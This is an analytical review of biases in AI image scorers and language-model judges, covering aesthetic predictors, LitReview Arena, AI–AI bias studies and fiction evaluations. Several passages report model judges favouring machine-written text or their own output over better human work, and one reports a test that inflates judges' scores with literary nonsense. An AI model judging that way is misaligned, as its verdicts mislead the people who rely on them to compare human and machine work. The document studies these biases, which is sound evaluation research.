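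Ma and colleagues started with about five million images and used an aesthetic model to find the best in each category. They found that the obvious choice, an open-source predictor from the non-profit LAION, had "a strong preference for oil painting". They worried that this didn't reflect what people like, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly annotated images.

HPSv3 treated high scores for oil paintings as a fault and corrected it before choosing its examples of good real images, which is reasonable if the aim is to judge photographs. The model probably learned about painted surfaces mostly from generated imitations. Its training data would then contain plenty of evidence that people like crisp digital pictures in the style of oil paintings, but very little about whether they like real oil paintings.

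Image size also matters, because every image was shrunk to about 448 by 448 pixels for training. A large canvas loses most of its brushwork at that scale, while a generated picture with a clear subject and strong colours is probably affected less.

### How the filters remove contested taste

The selection of annotators narrowed the range of taste further. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The pairs came from a set of 600 labelled by 20 artists, who agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Someone who shared the artists' choice on 80% of all pairs would pass about 63% of the time, while someone who shared it on 60% would pass only about 5% of the time.

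Many of HPSv3's labels come from people who agree with professional artists, which should bring its scores closer to the expert standard. But agreement about generated pictures and photographs may not carry over to paintings, and the test for agreement also removed people whose taste was consistent but unusual.

The annotators were also fairly young, with about 89% between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage and say the group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". In the two examples with reported timings, annotators took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds per pair, which is enough time to notice a deformed hand but too little to come to appreciate a difficult painting.

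The requirement of more than 95% confidence for each training pair probably matters most. In one published example, a vote of 8 to 1 counted as 98% confidence. Guo and colleagues object that this filter discards the disagreement that would reveal unconventional preferences. They're right, and a simple calculation shows the effect can be large.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a pretty picture and 30% prefer a strange one. Nine people vote, and the pair is usable only if at least eight agree. The pretty picture gets at least eight votes 19.6% of the time, and the strange one does 0.04% of the time. The rule therefore discards about 80% of such pairs. Among the rest, the pretty picture wins about 450 times for every win by the strange one.

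HPSv3 is trained on the votes left after filtering. A scorer that reproduced the original 70–30 split would score the pretty picture 0.85 points higher, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70. One that reproduced the filtered votes would score it about 6.1 points higher. The filter keeps the same winner but shrinks the minority's share of the votes from 30% to almost zero.

The real effect must be smaller than in this example. Only about 650,000 of the 1.5 million training pairs come from Ma and colleagues' own annotation project. Most of the others come from older datasets or from the choices of Midjourney users, where a single user's choice could count. HPSv3 also has to give similar pictures similar scores, so it can't fit every pair exactly. Still, the calculation plausibly explains why the score gaps between polished and unpolished pictures are so much wider than the gaps in blind votes.

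Ma and colleagues had a good reason to filter, since some annotators click carelessly and a model trained on those clicks learns noise. They cite the rise in average agreement, from 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset to 76.5%, as a sign of better data. But a filter based on agreement treats careless votes and sincere minority votes the same way. This does little harm when a picture shows a hand with six fingers, but if a third of viewers love a painting, it removes most of what a model could have learned from the votes.

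### The predictor that liked Paris streets

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the open-source model that Ma and colleagues decided against, has a very different record with paintings. It uses only the image, without a prompt, to predict how much people would like it on a scale from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. Most of the works were by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The researchers focused on scores of 6.5 or more, a common threshold for "high-quality" images in AI research.

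| WikiArt group | Median score | Works scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 of 170 |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 of 13,060 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 of 762 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 |
| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 0 of 107 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 of 479 |
| Pop Art | 5.05 | 2 of 1,483 |
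| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0 of 2,782 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted French city scenes, mostly of Paris. Their paintings make up about 0.5% of the collection but about a sixth of the works that scored 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored as high as 6.

Taylor and colleagues didn't compare the paintings with generated pictures, but *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same predictor to score pictures from six generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, averaged 5.88 with simple prompts, about the same as the median Realist or Impressionist painting. The five newer generators averaged between 6.40 and 6.64, so the typical picture from any of these models scored well above the typical Picasso. This comparison sets averages against medians, and the subjects differ. Mismatched prompts can't explain the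 gap, though, because the predictor doesn't use prompts.

The predictor ranks most styles of painting low, but the median scores for Cortès and Blanchard are higher than the average of every generator in the test. Being a painting therefore can't by itself explain a low score. The predictor gives higher scores to pleasant, easily readable scenes than to other kinds of art, and generators produce many such scenes.

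Ranking Cortès above Picasso has not been shown to reverse the order trained judges would choose if they didn't know who made the paintings. Picasso has been far more influential, but influence doesn't tell us how his work would fare in a blind comparison, and any trained judge would recognise many of his works. Plenty of people would rather have a painting of a rainy Paris boulevard on the wall than a Cubist portrait.

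A bias towards attractive views would explain the predictor's scores better than Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the predictor measures photorealism. Impressionism has a slightly higher median score than Realism, and few people would mistake an Impressionist painting for a photograph. When the researchers ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or more. Sixty of those were Japanese woodblock prints, which have flat colours and bold outlines. Hokusai made 32 of the 177.

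Scores also differ widely between the museum's departments. The median was 5.73 for European Paintings, 4.73 for Modern and Contemporary Art, 4.56 for Islamic Art and 4.29 for Greek and Roman Art. No work from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. Taylor and colleagues see a Western bias, and they may be right, but many of these departments hold mostly three-dimensional objects. A museum photographs a Greek vase to document it, so a low score may reflect the photograph rather than the vase. Scores for two-dimensional works are a better test for bias.

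### Whose ratings trained it

Taylor and colleagues traced how the predictor came about from public code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built it by himself. Its training data came from three sources:

- AVA supplied 255,530 photographs, with an average of 210 ratings each from members of an English-language photography competition site.
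- Simulacra Aesthetic Captions supplied 146,372 AI-generated images, which 294 AI enthusiasts rated. The 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of the ratings.
- LAION-Logos supplied 26,730 images from the web, which 18 volunteers rated.

In the last two collections, the typical image has a single rating. About 40% of the predictor's training images were therefore scored by a group of at most 312 people, usually by only one person per image. Schuhmann said in the video that he compared designs by looking at the results and used each dataset once because this suited his "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve the model, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

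Schuhmann chose which version of the predictor to release by his own taste, and no panel of artists or critics checked his choice. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor follows one man's taste, but this goes a bit too far, because other people cast tens of millions of votes on the AVA photographs.

AVA scores aren't comparable across contests, because competition members rated each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes. The AVA paper reports that contests with unhappy themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A model trained on the raw averages may therefore learn to give lower scores to images that convey fear. HPSv3 was trained on different data, but AVA shows that a bias against negative emotions can begin with human raters.

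The same researchers noticed that photographs with widely divided votes were often unconventional, for example in their use of new techniques. Averaging hides this division. If every voter gives one photograph a 5, while another gets a 1 from half the voters and a 9 from the rest, both average 5. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, trained the predictor on average scores, and HPSv3 discarded most of its divided votes. Both choices removed evidence from the training data that some people loved an unusual picture.

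These raters may have caused the low scores for Cubism, but that is still an inference. Photographs make up 60% of the training images, so a preference for scenes that look good in photographs would be unsurprising. To test the inference directly, researchers could train the same model on ratings from painters or curators and run it on WikiArt again.

### A score that decides what models see

LAION used the predictor to choose training images for other models. It selected about 1.2 billion of the 5.86 billion image–text pairs in its LAION-5B collection, keeping those with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection. A stricter set contains about 625,000 images that score 6.5 or more, and researchers often use it to fine-tune and test image generators.

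A cutoff can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in which works are kept. Picasso's median is about 1.6 points below that of Cortès, but a cutoff of 6.5 would keep 97% of Cortès's works on WikiArt and only one of Picasso's 762. At 4.5, most works in either group would pass. The filter's effect on art therefore depends as much on the developer's choice of cutoff as on the scores.

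The stricter set includes plenty of human work. Taylor and colleagues found that it draws heavily on sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their pictures, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. But images whose captions mention women are more common in it than chance would predict, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people are less common. The set may contain many attractive portraits by a working illustrator but almost nothing by an equally skilled abstract painter.

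### Scorers that mark down detail

The evidence so far suggests that scorers give polished pictures high scores because their raters did. Ba and colleagues describe a different fault, arguing that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to pictures that are richer than their prompts, even though people like the richness. If they are right, some low scores would be wrong even as measures of popular taste.

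Their explanation concerns how CLIP compares a picture with a text. They approximate its score as:

CLIP score ≈ shared / √(text × (shared + extra))

Here "text" is the amount of information in the prompt, "shared" is how much of it appears in the picture, and "extra" is the amount of information in the picture that isn't in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them. With 5 units of extra detail, the score is 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 units, it falls to 0.50, although the picture still shows everything in the prompt. The formula is a rough model of CLIP, not its actual calculation, but it clearly predicts that unrequested detail should lower the score.

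Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had language models add details of style and atmosphere. Six image generators then made pictures from both versions. For every generator, CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore gave the pictures from the longer prompts lower average scores, while the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, gave them higher scores.

The averages fell consistently, but most of the drops are tiny. HPSv2's averages fell by between 0.001 and 0.003, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of its scores for ordinary Nano Banana pictures in Guo and colleagues' tests (0.036). ImageReward's average fell by a more substantial 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by less than 0.1 for each of the other generators.

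Another test by Ba and colleagues provides evidence against a penalty for detail. They paired detailed pictures from a recent generator with older pictures that users had preferred in earlier votes. PickScore scored the detailed picture higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72% and CLIP in 53%. This doesn't disprove the penalty, since the newer generator may have made better pictures, but it does show that any such penalty is usually too weak to decide the outcome.

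Ba and colleagues also didn't have people vote on whether they preferred the detailed pictures to the simple ones. They treated the detailed pictures as better because of how they had made them. Experts checked a sample of 1,000, but only to see whether the prompts and pictures met the requirements. Some viewers may have found the detailed pictures overdone. Ba and colleagues' new scorers rank the detailed picture first 100% of the time, but they learned from labels that always put it first. Since all the detailed pictures came from one generator, the scorers may partly have learned to recognise its look.

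BLIP and CLIP do best in Guo and colleagues' test and worst in Ba and colleagues' for the same reason: their scores depend heavily on how closely a picture matches its prompt. This helps when the prompt specifies blur and one picture is blurred, but hurts when a picture adds a glowing sky that isn't in the prompt. BLIP is therefore useful for checking whether a model can match a picture to words, but it would be a poor way to judge art.

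A penalty for detail explains little of why the paintings score low. The LAION predictor doesn't compare pictures with text, so its low scores for Picasso must have another cause. BLIP gives correctly captioned paintings a near-perfect average score, so it can hardly be penalizing brushwork that the captions omit. Ba and colleagues didn't test HPSv3, which uses neither CLIP nor BLIP and whose annotators were told to value fine detail. If HPSv3 underrates paintings even by popular standards, the shortage of paintings in its training data and the loss of divided votes are more likely reasons.

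## Scholarly writing ranked by experts and by language models

Reversals are easier to establish for literature reviews, which summarize what a field knows, than for paintings. Zhao and colleagues found their reversal on LitReview Arena, where researchers and a model judge compared drafts from the same ten sources, one human and nine machine.

### The same drafts in two rankings

Zhao and colleagues took their topics from surveys of AI research published between 2022 and 2025 with more than 50 citations. A language model condensed each survey into a short topic, and nine AI systems wrote a literature review on it. Four were agentic systems, which can search for papers and work in several steps, and the other five were ordinary language models.

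The 105 judges had experience of writing AI papers. They filled in a questionnaire about their research areas, their publications and the papers they knew best, so that each comparison could go to someone familiar with the topic. The judges saw two drafts side by side, without names and in random order. They could look up the cited papers, and they had to give written reasons. They answered five questions about each pair:

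- Which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers?
- Which one backs up its main claims better with citations?
- Which one organises the field more clearly?
- Which one identifies more important and less obvious gaps in the research?
- Which one would a researcher rather have as a starting point?

Zhao and colleagues call the last of these overall utility. They collected about 3,000 judgements, each with five answers.

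The model judge was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It answered the same questions for 500 of the comparisons. Its prompt contained the questions and the two drafts but no examples of expert verdicts, which is why Zhao and colleagues call it uncalibrated. They then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to each set of answers. These are the ratings for overall utility:

| Source of the drafts | Experts' rating | Model judge's rating |
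|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 (1st) | 310 (8th) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 (2nd) | 2490 (1st) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 (3rd) | 2096 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 (4th) | 1068 (4th) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 (5th) | 1370 (3rd) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6th) | 761 (6th) |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 (7th) | 923 (5th) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8th) | 521 (7th) |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9th) | 251 (9th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10th) | 165 (10th) |

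Experts' ratings put the human drafts 220 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which means they should win about 78% of the time. The model judge's ratings put them 2,180 points behind, which implies one win in about 280,000 comparisons. Five hundred comparisons are too few to establish such long odds. When one side loses nearly every time, the formula can always fit the results a little better by moving the ratings further apart, so the exact size of the gap means little. It is safer to conclude only that this judge would almost always choose GPT-5.2's draft.

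The experts' ratings also call for some caution. Human drafts won 77% of their 904 decided comparisons with machine drafts. The ratings imply that human drafts would have won about 95% if they had faced all nine systems equally often. Either the human drafts mostly faced strong systems, or the ratings overstate their lead over the weaker ones.

The human drafts ranked first on all five questions, sometimes narrowly. On support for claims they led GPT-5.2 by 29 points, which means they would win only slightly more than half the time. On research gaps they led the best system, Sonar Deep Research, by 199 points. In a separate test on some of the topics, Open Deep Research, a system designed for this kind of work, came within 80 points of the human drafts on overall utility, a gap at which the human draft would win about 61% of the time. The human lead was much larger in a small biology pilot,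 at 674 points over the average agentic system.

### Where the human drafts came from

The reversal is weaker evidence than it could be because Zhao and colleagues do not explain, in the paper or its appendix, how they prepared the human drafts or whether these matched the machine drafts in length and formatting.

That matters because the topics came from well-known surveys. If the human drafts were those surveys, or extracts from them, some experts may have recognised them. The experts would also have been comparing months of work, probably peer reviewed, with a single machine run. The way the human drafts were prepared could also have hurt them with the model judge. For example, text copied from a PDF often loses its headings and picks up broken lines, and a judge might mark it down for that.

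Even experts who didn't recognise a draft may have guessed that a person wrote it, and people rate poems higher when they believe a poet wrote them. But a general dislike of machine prose wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 nearly tied on support for claims, or why Open Deep Research did so well.

The experts' reasons also suggest that they were judging content. One expert compared two machine-written reviews of the brain's dopamine reward system and marked one down on coverage because it didn't explain that the field has no unified account of the circuit. A judge would have to know the field to notice that omission.

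### Why agreement between judges proves little

Zhao and colleagues also ran a second model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and measured how often it agreed with Qwen3-235B. The table compares that rate with the rates of agreement among the experts and between the experts and Qwen3-235B.

| Question | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.586 | 0.833 | 0.783 |
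| Support for claims | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.747 |
| Structure | 0.598 | 0.639 | 0.747 |
| Research gaps | 0.620 | 0.556 | 0.739 |
| Overall utility | 0.606 | 0.861 | 0.747 |

In the last column, the judges agree with each other on overall utility about 75% of the time. A developer who saw only that column could overestimate their reliability, because two judges can agree by making the same mistakes.

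A rough calculation shows how much of that may be going on. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, namely the experts' choice, and each judge finds it 60.6% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 36.7% of the time and both wrong 15.5% of the time, so they would agree on about 52% of comparisons. To agree on 74.7%, they must both be wrong about 27% of the time. The two judges would then be sharing far more errors than chance would produce. (Zhao and colleagues don't report DeepSeek's accuracy, so the calculation assumes it equals Qwen's.)

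Qwen's score of 0.606 slightly understates its performance as a judge. Whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts, Qwen got half a point whatever it chose, which pulls its score towards 0.5. Even so, the score is far below the experts' 0.861.

On support for claims, experts agreed with each other only 55.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them about as often. On research gaps, the judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. Zhao and colleagues write that experts agree more than judges do on structure and research gaps, but their figures show the opposite. The evidence against the judge therefore comes mainly from coverage and overall utility, where the experts clearly share a standard.

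### A judge that ranks machines well

With the human drafts left out, the two leaderboards are almost identical. The judge swaps Claude Opus 4.5 with Qwen Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research with Qwen3 235B, and every other system keeps its place. The rank correlation between the two lists of nine machines is 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding the human drafts lowers it to 0.64. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467 for this judge, possibly because they compared it with the experts on the 500 sampled comparisons alone.)

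A developer could use this judge to choose between AI systems, because it ranks them in nearly the same order as experts would. But it would be badly misleading as evidence that a system writes better reviews than people do. A leaderboard that left out human-written reviews would not have revealed this problem.

The judge also ranks GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro below the human drafts. By its ratings, a human draft would beat Gemini's about 70% of the time, so it can't simply be ranking all machine text above human text. It seems to give higher ratings to drafts with some feature that is common in the better systems' output but lacking in the human drafts and the weakest systems' output. Length and layout are obvious candidates because they strongly influence voters in chat arenas, but testing them would require measurements of the drafts.

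Other models did better as judges. Without calibration, GPT-5.4's ranking had a correlation of 0.770 with the experts', and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of 0.809. Rankings with correlations this high could still have the same fault. If a judge put all nine machines in the experts' order but dropped the human drafts from first to sixth, the correlation would still be 0.82. Zhao and colleagues publish a full leaderboard only for Qwen, so it isn't clear whether the stronger judges also rank the human drafts low. LitJudge, their version with expert examples in the prompt, came closer to the experts with every model they tried.

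### Research papers and office work

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on sections of research papers. The judges preferred a model's text to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Qwen or to literature reviews.

On the Elo scale, that puts the model's text about 95 to 295 points ahead. This preference is clear but far less lopsided than Qwen's ratings of GPT-5.2. Without judgments from blinded readers in the same field, though, the result shows only that the human text ranked lower.

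The research group Epoch AI has found something similar with newer models and a wider range of work. Its staff test models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grade the results as they would a colleague's. The first round gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

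*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The work was better by the standard of Epoch's staff, who are naturally attached to their own house style. Still, the finding suggests that the problem persists in more capable models, which matters because most research on it uses models from 2024 or earlier.

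### Choosing a product by its description

The best-known of those experiments comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. They then had the same models choose between the human and machine descriptions of each item, presenting each pair in both orders.

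The prompts asked the models to choose between the items described rather than judge the writing. For papers, the prompt asked which one belonged in a literature review. Both abstracts described the same paper, so a model that consistently chose the machine-written one was treating prose style as evidence about the research. Laurito and colleagues also asked the models to match the length of the human abstracts, because the machine versions were otherwise two to three times as long.

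To check whether the machine descriptions were simply better, they had 13 research assistants make the same choices blind. With GPT-4 as the writer, the machine version won this often:

| Item | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People and models disagreed most clearly about product descriptions, where people mostly preferred the human version and the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. For scientific papers, both groups leaned towards the machine's version, the models more strongly. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) called the result for papers inconclusive and allowed that language models might be better than scientists at writing abstracts.

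That caution still seems right, because only six assistants judged each set of items, and they were not scientists chosen for their knowledge of the papers. A panel of researchers might have liked the machine abstracts more or less than the assistants did.

The finding drew a letter and a reply in the same journal in 2025. The letter, by Z. Yu, concerns the broader implications for decision-making systems. The reply's title mentions datasets and human judges, and the judges are the study's weakest part.

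### Their own prose or any machine's prose

A language model might prefer machine text because it favours its own writing, which researchers call self-preference, or because language models favour the same kinds of writing. Never letting a model judge its own work would easily avoid self-preference, but a shared preference would remain whichever model did the judging.

Laurito and colleagues' data can separate the two, because the same five models both wrote and chose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 recorded choices and fitted this formula:

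share choosing the machine text = average + writer's appeal + chooser's leaning + own-model bonus

The writer's appeal is the tendency of all the models to choose one model's descriptions. The chooser's leaning is one model's tendency to choose machine text in general. The bonus applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model. In a complete five-by-five grid, the bonus equals the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty.

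The bonus was 1.9 percentage points overall, with 1.3 for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. To see whether chance could produce the overall bonus, Żatuchin recalculated it for all 120 ways of pairing each writer with a chooser counted as its "own". Seventeen of the 120 gave a bonus at least as large, so the result is compatible with no self-preference. The data would very probably have revealed a bonus of 5 points, but they can't rule out one of 2 or 3.

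The shared preference is far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business, but the calculation uses public data, so anyone can repeat it.

Models sometimes choose a text by its position, which complicates individual results but doesn't seem to change this conclusion. In the runs that recorded this effect, a typical model decided about 40% of items by the order of the two texts. Showing each pair in both orders pulls these choices towards an even split, which hides some of the preference for machine text. Where Żatuchin could check, order mattered about equally for a model's own text and for other models' text.

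Other studies have found self-preference, though Żatuchin's survey describes the effect as small and inconsistent. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down. Awuni and colleagues (2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even when no judge scored its own output. Some apparent bias is justified. On tasks with checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

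The LitReview Arena results fit a taste shared among language models better than they fit self-preference. Qwen3-235B ranked both Qwen entries one place higher among the machine systems than the experts did, which might reflect slight self-preference or chance. But it ranked the human drafts seven places lower than the experts did, and it ranked an OpenAI system first.

### Familiar text and named authors

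A shared taste among model judges may come from familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that model judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Models learn from much of the same material, so one model's prose is probably easy for another to predict. An expert's less standard phrasing would then get lower scores from every judge. Familiarity can't fully explain the rankings, because GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably write predictable prose too, and Qwen ranked them last.

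A preference for machine authorship itself is a much less likely explanation, because models tend to favour human authors when told who wrote a text. The Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two texts, one by a human and one by an AI, better captured a given style. The researchers sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Both groups favoured the text labelled as human, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as the people's. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* also reports that models judge identical text differently when told its source, and that they generally favour text attributed to humans over text attributed to other AIs.

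Labeling the human drafts "human expert" might therefore raise their rating, but it would do so by adding a second bias, because the label would help a weak draft as much as a good one.

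## Fiction and experimental prose scored by language models

Some model judges have ranked human fiction very low, below machine stories that readers found about as good, while others have put Kafka and Woolf far above machine stories. The tests used different kinds of human writing and different generations of models, and in some the judge could have recognised the texts.

### Eleven marks for a short story

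Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from other users' premises. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 stories from different premises on the forum. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories for 11 qualities on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, did the same, scoring each quality in a separate query so that one score couldn't influence the next.

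The table gives the average scores for six of the qualities.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

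The readers' scores differed significantly only for elaboration and authenticity, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including creativity and originality.

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for the AI stories a strong bias, but the readers shared it. They scored the AI stories higher on ten of the 11 qualities, all but surprise. Averaged over all 11, the AI stories led by 0.14 points among readers and by 0.40 with the judge. On creativity the leads were almost identical (0.11 among readers and 0.10 with the judge), and the lead in the judge's scores is statistically significant only because those scores barely vary. The judge's scores seem to exaggerate a preference that the readers held weakly. The 5-point cap on scores may hide some of the exaggeration.

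The judge's scores probably crowd near the top partly because of its instructions. For readers, 5 meant "excellent", but the judge was told to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, and a fairly ordinary story can contain clear evidence of imagination. That would help explain why stories by Reddit users averaged 4.90 for creativity. The crowding also makes the judge useless for choosing between the five models, whereas the model judge of literature reviews, which compared drafts in pairs, ranked machine systems almost as experts did.

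Among the human stories, the judge's scores correlated weakly with the readers' scores for elaboration (Kendall's tau = 0.31) and creativity (0.23), and hardly at all for surprise (0.01). However, the stories averaged only about 2.2 readers each, so the readers' average scores are noisy, and even a perfect judge couldn't have matched them closely.

Llama tended to give higher marks to more predictable text, as did the judges that Wataoka and colleagues tested. This held for all 11 qualities and was clearest for originality and novelty, where one might expect the opposite. Readers had the same tendency, but more weakly. Llama wrote none of the stories, so its preference for the AI ones looks like a taste that language models share rather than self-preference.

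These results provide little evidence about expert fiction, because amateurs wrote the human stories. Machine translation may also have weakened the comparison. All but ten of the 115 volunteers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many volunteers were probably judging human plots in Gemini's prose.

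### Choosing between two machine texts

A language model can misjudge fiction even when no human writer is involved. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from fiction and poetry to advertisements. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair went into the set if the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

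Fourteen language models then picked the better text in each pair, matching the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7%. The best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

Many individual judges were clearly not guessing, although Ying and colleagues describe the judges' average as indistinguishable from chance. On 600 Chinese pairs, random guessing would nearly always score between 46% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0%, which means o3 systematically disagreed with the annotators. Averaging o3's score with those of better judges makes both look random.

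In Ying and colleagues' genre scores, the 14 judges did much better on Chinese fiction, where they averaged about 66% and all beat 50%, than on English fiction, where they averaged about 53%. The largest differences between genres are less reliable. For example, one reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry looks like 2 right answers out of only 11.

The best reward model writes out its reasoning before it scores, and Ying and colleagues suggest this is why it does well. But two other reward models of the same design reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general models that reason at length had no advantage as judges. Something else about the best model, perhaps its training data, must explain much of its lead.

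Every text in the set is machine-written, so no human work was ranked here. But the results show that many judges can't reliably tell competent prose from creative prose once the obvious errors are gone. A judge with that weakness could rank a good human story low because it fails to detect the story's strengths.

### Nonsense in a literary style

Language models can also overrate writing that looks experimental. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes a test by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He took three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera, and rewrote them many times with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He then asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were close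 to gibberish, but the models gave a high rating to one that included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin, who wasn't involved, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear people are very different. His objection is fair because The Star mentions no human ratings of the same sentences. A word like "eschaton" might well impress some readers too.

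Heilig's result makes it less likely that low ranks come simply from model judges penalizing difficult prose, because these sentences should then have scored low. The judges seem instead to respond to rare words, fragments and a gloomy atmosphere, whether or not the sentences mean anything. Such a judge might give real experimental prose and a hollow imitation the same high score, so high marks for Joyce would be poor evidence that it understands his prose.

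After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began labelling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. Such test sentences may stop working once they are public.

### Kafka, pulp magazines and prize-winning novels

In *SAGE*, by Wang and Zhou (2026), human writers scored far higher than machines. GPT-5-mini judged 50 canonical stories by writers such as Joyce, Kafka and Woolf, 30 pulp stories from commercial magazines of 1880 to 1950, and 20 machine-written stories. It marked each story from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria in three groups: how the story treats culture and power, how it presents emotion, and how deeply it deals with questions such as mortality and moral choice. It then checked its own marks over several rounds.

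| Criteria | Canonical | Pulp | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and power | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Emotion | 4.15 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| Existential questions | 3.95 | 3.68 | 2.59 |
| Average | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.83 |

Human and machine stories differ by more than a point, while the difference between canonical and pulp stories isn't statistically significant. Wang and Zhou conclude that models can learn emotional patterns from fiction but struggle with cultural criticism and philosophy, which require a writer to take a stance.

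The machine stories are too weak to support that conclusion about current models. They came from a 2024 collection written by versions of the open-weight models Mistral, Gemma and Llama. Wang and Zhou wanted a range of quality, so they included five stories with average ratings and five with low ones. Half of the machine entries were therefore mediocre or worse even for their time, while editors, teachers and readers had selected the canonical human stories over decades. Almost any sensible judge would rank the human stories first.

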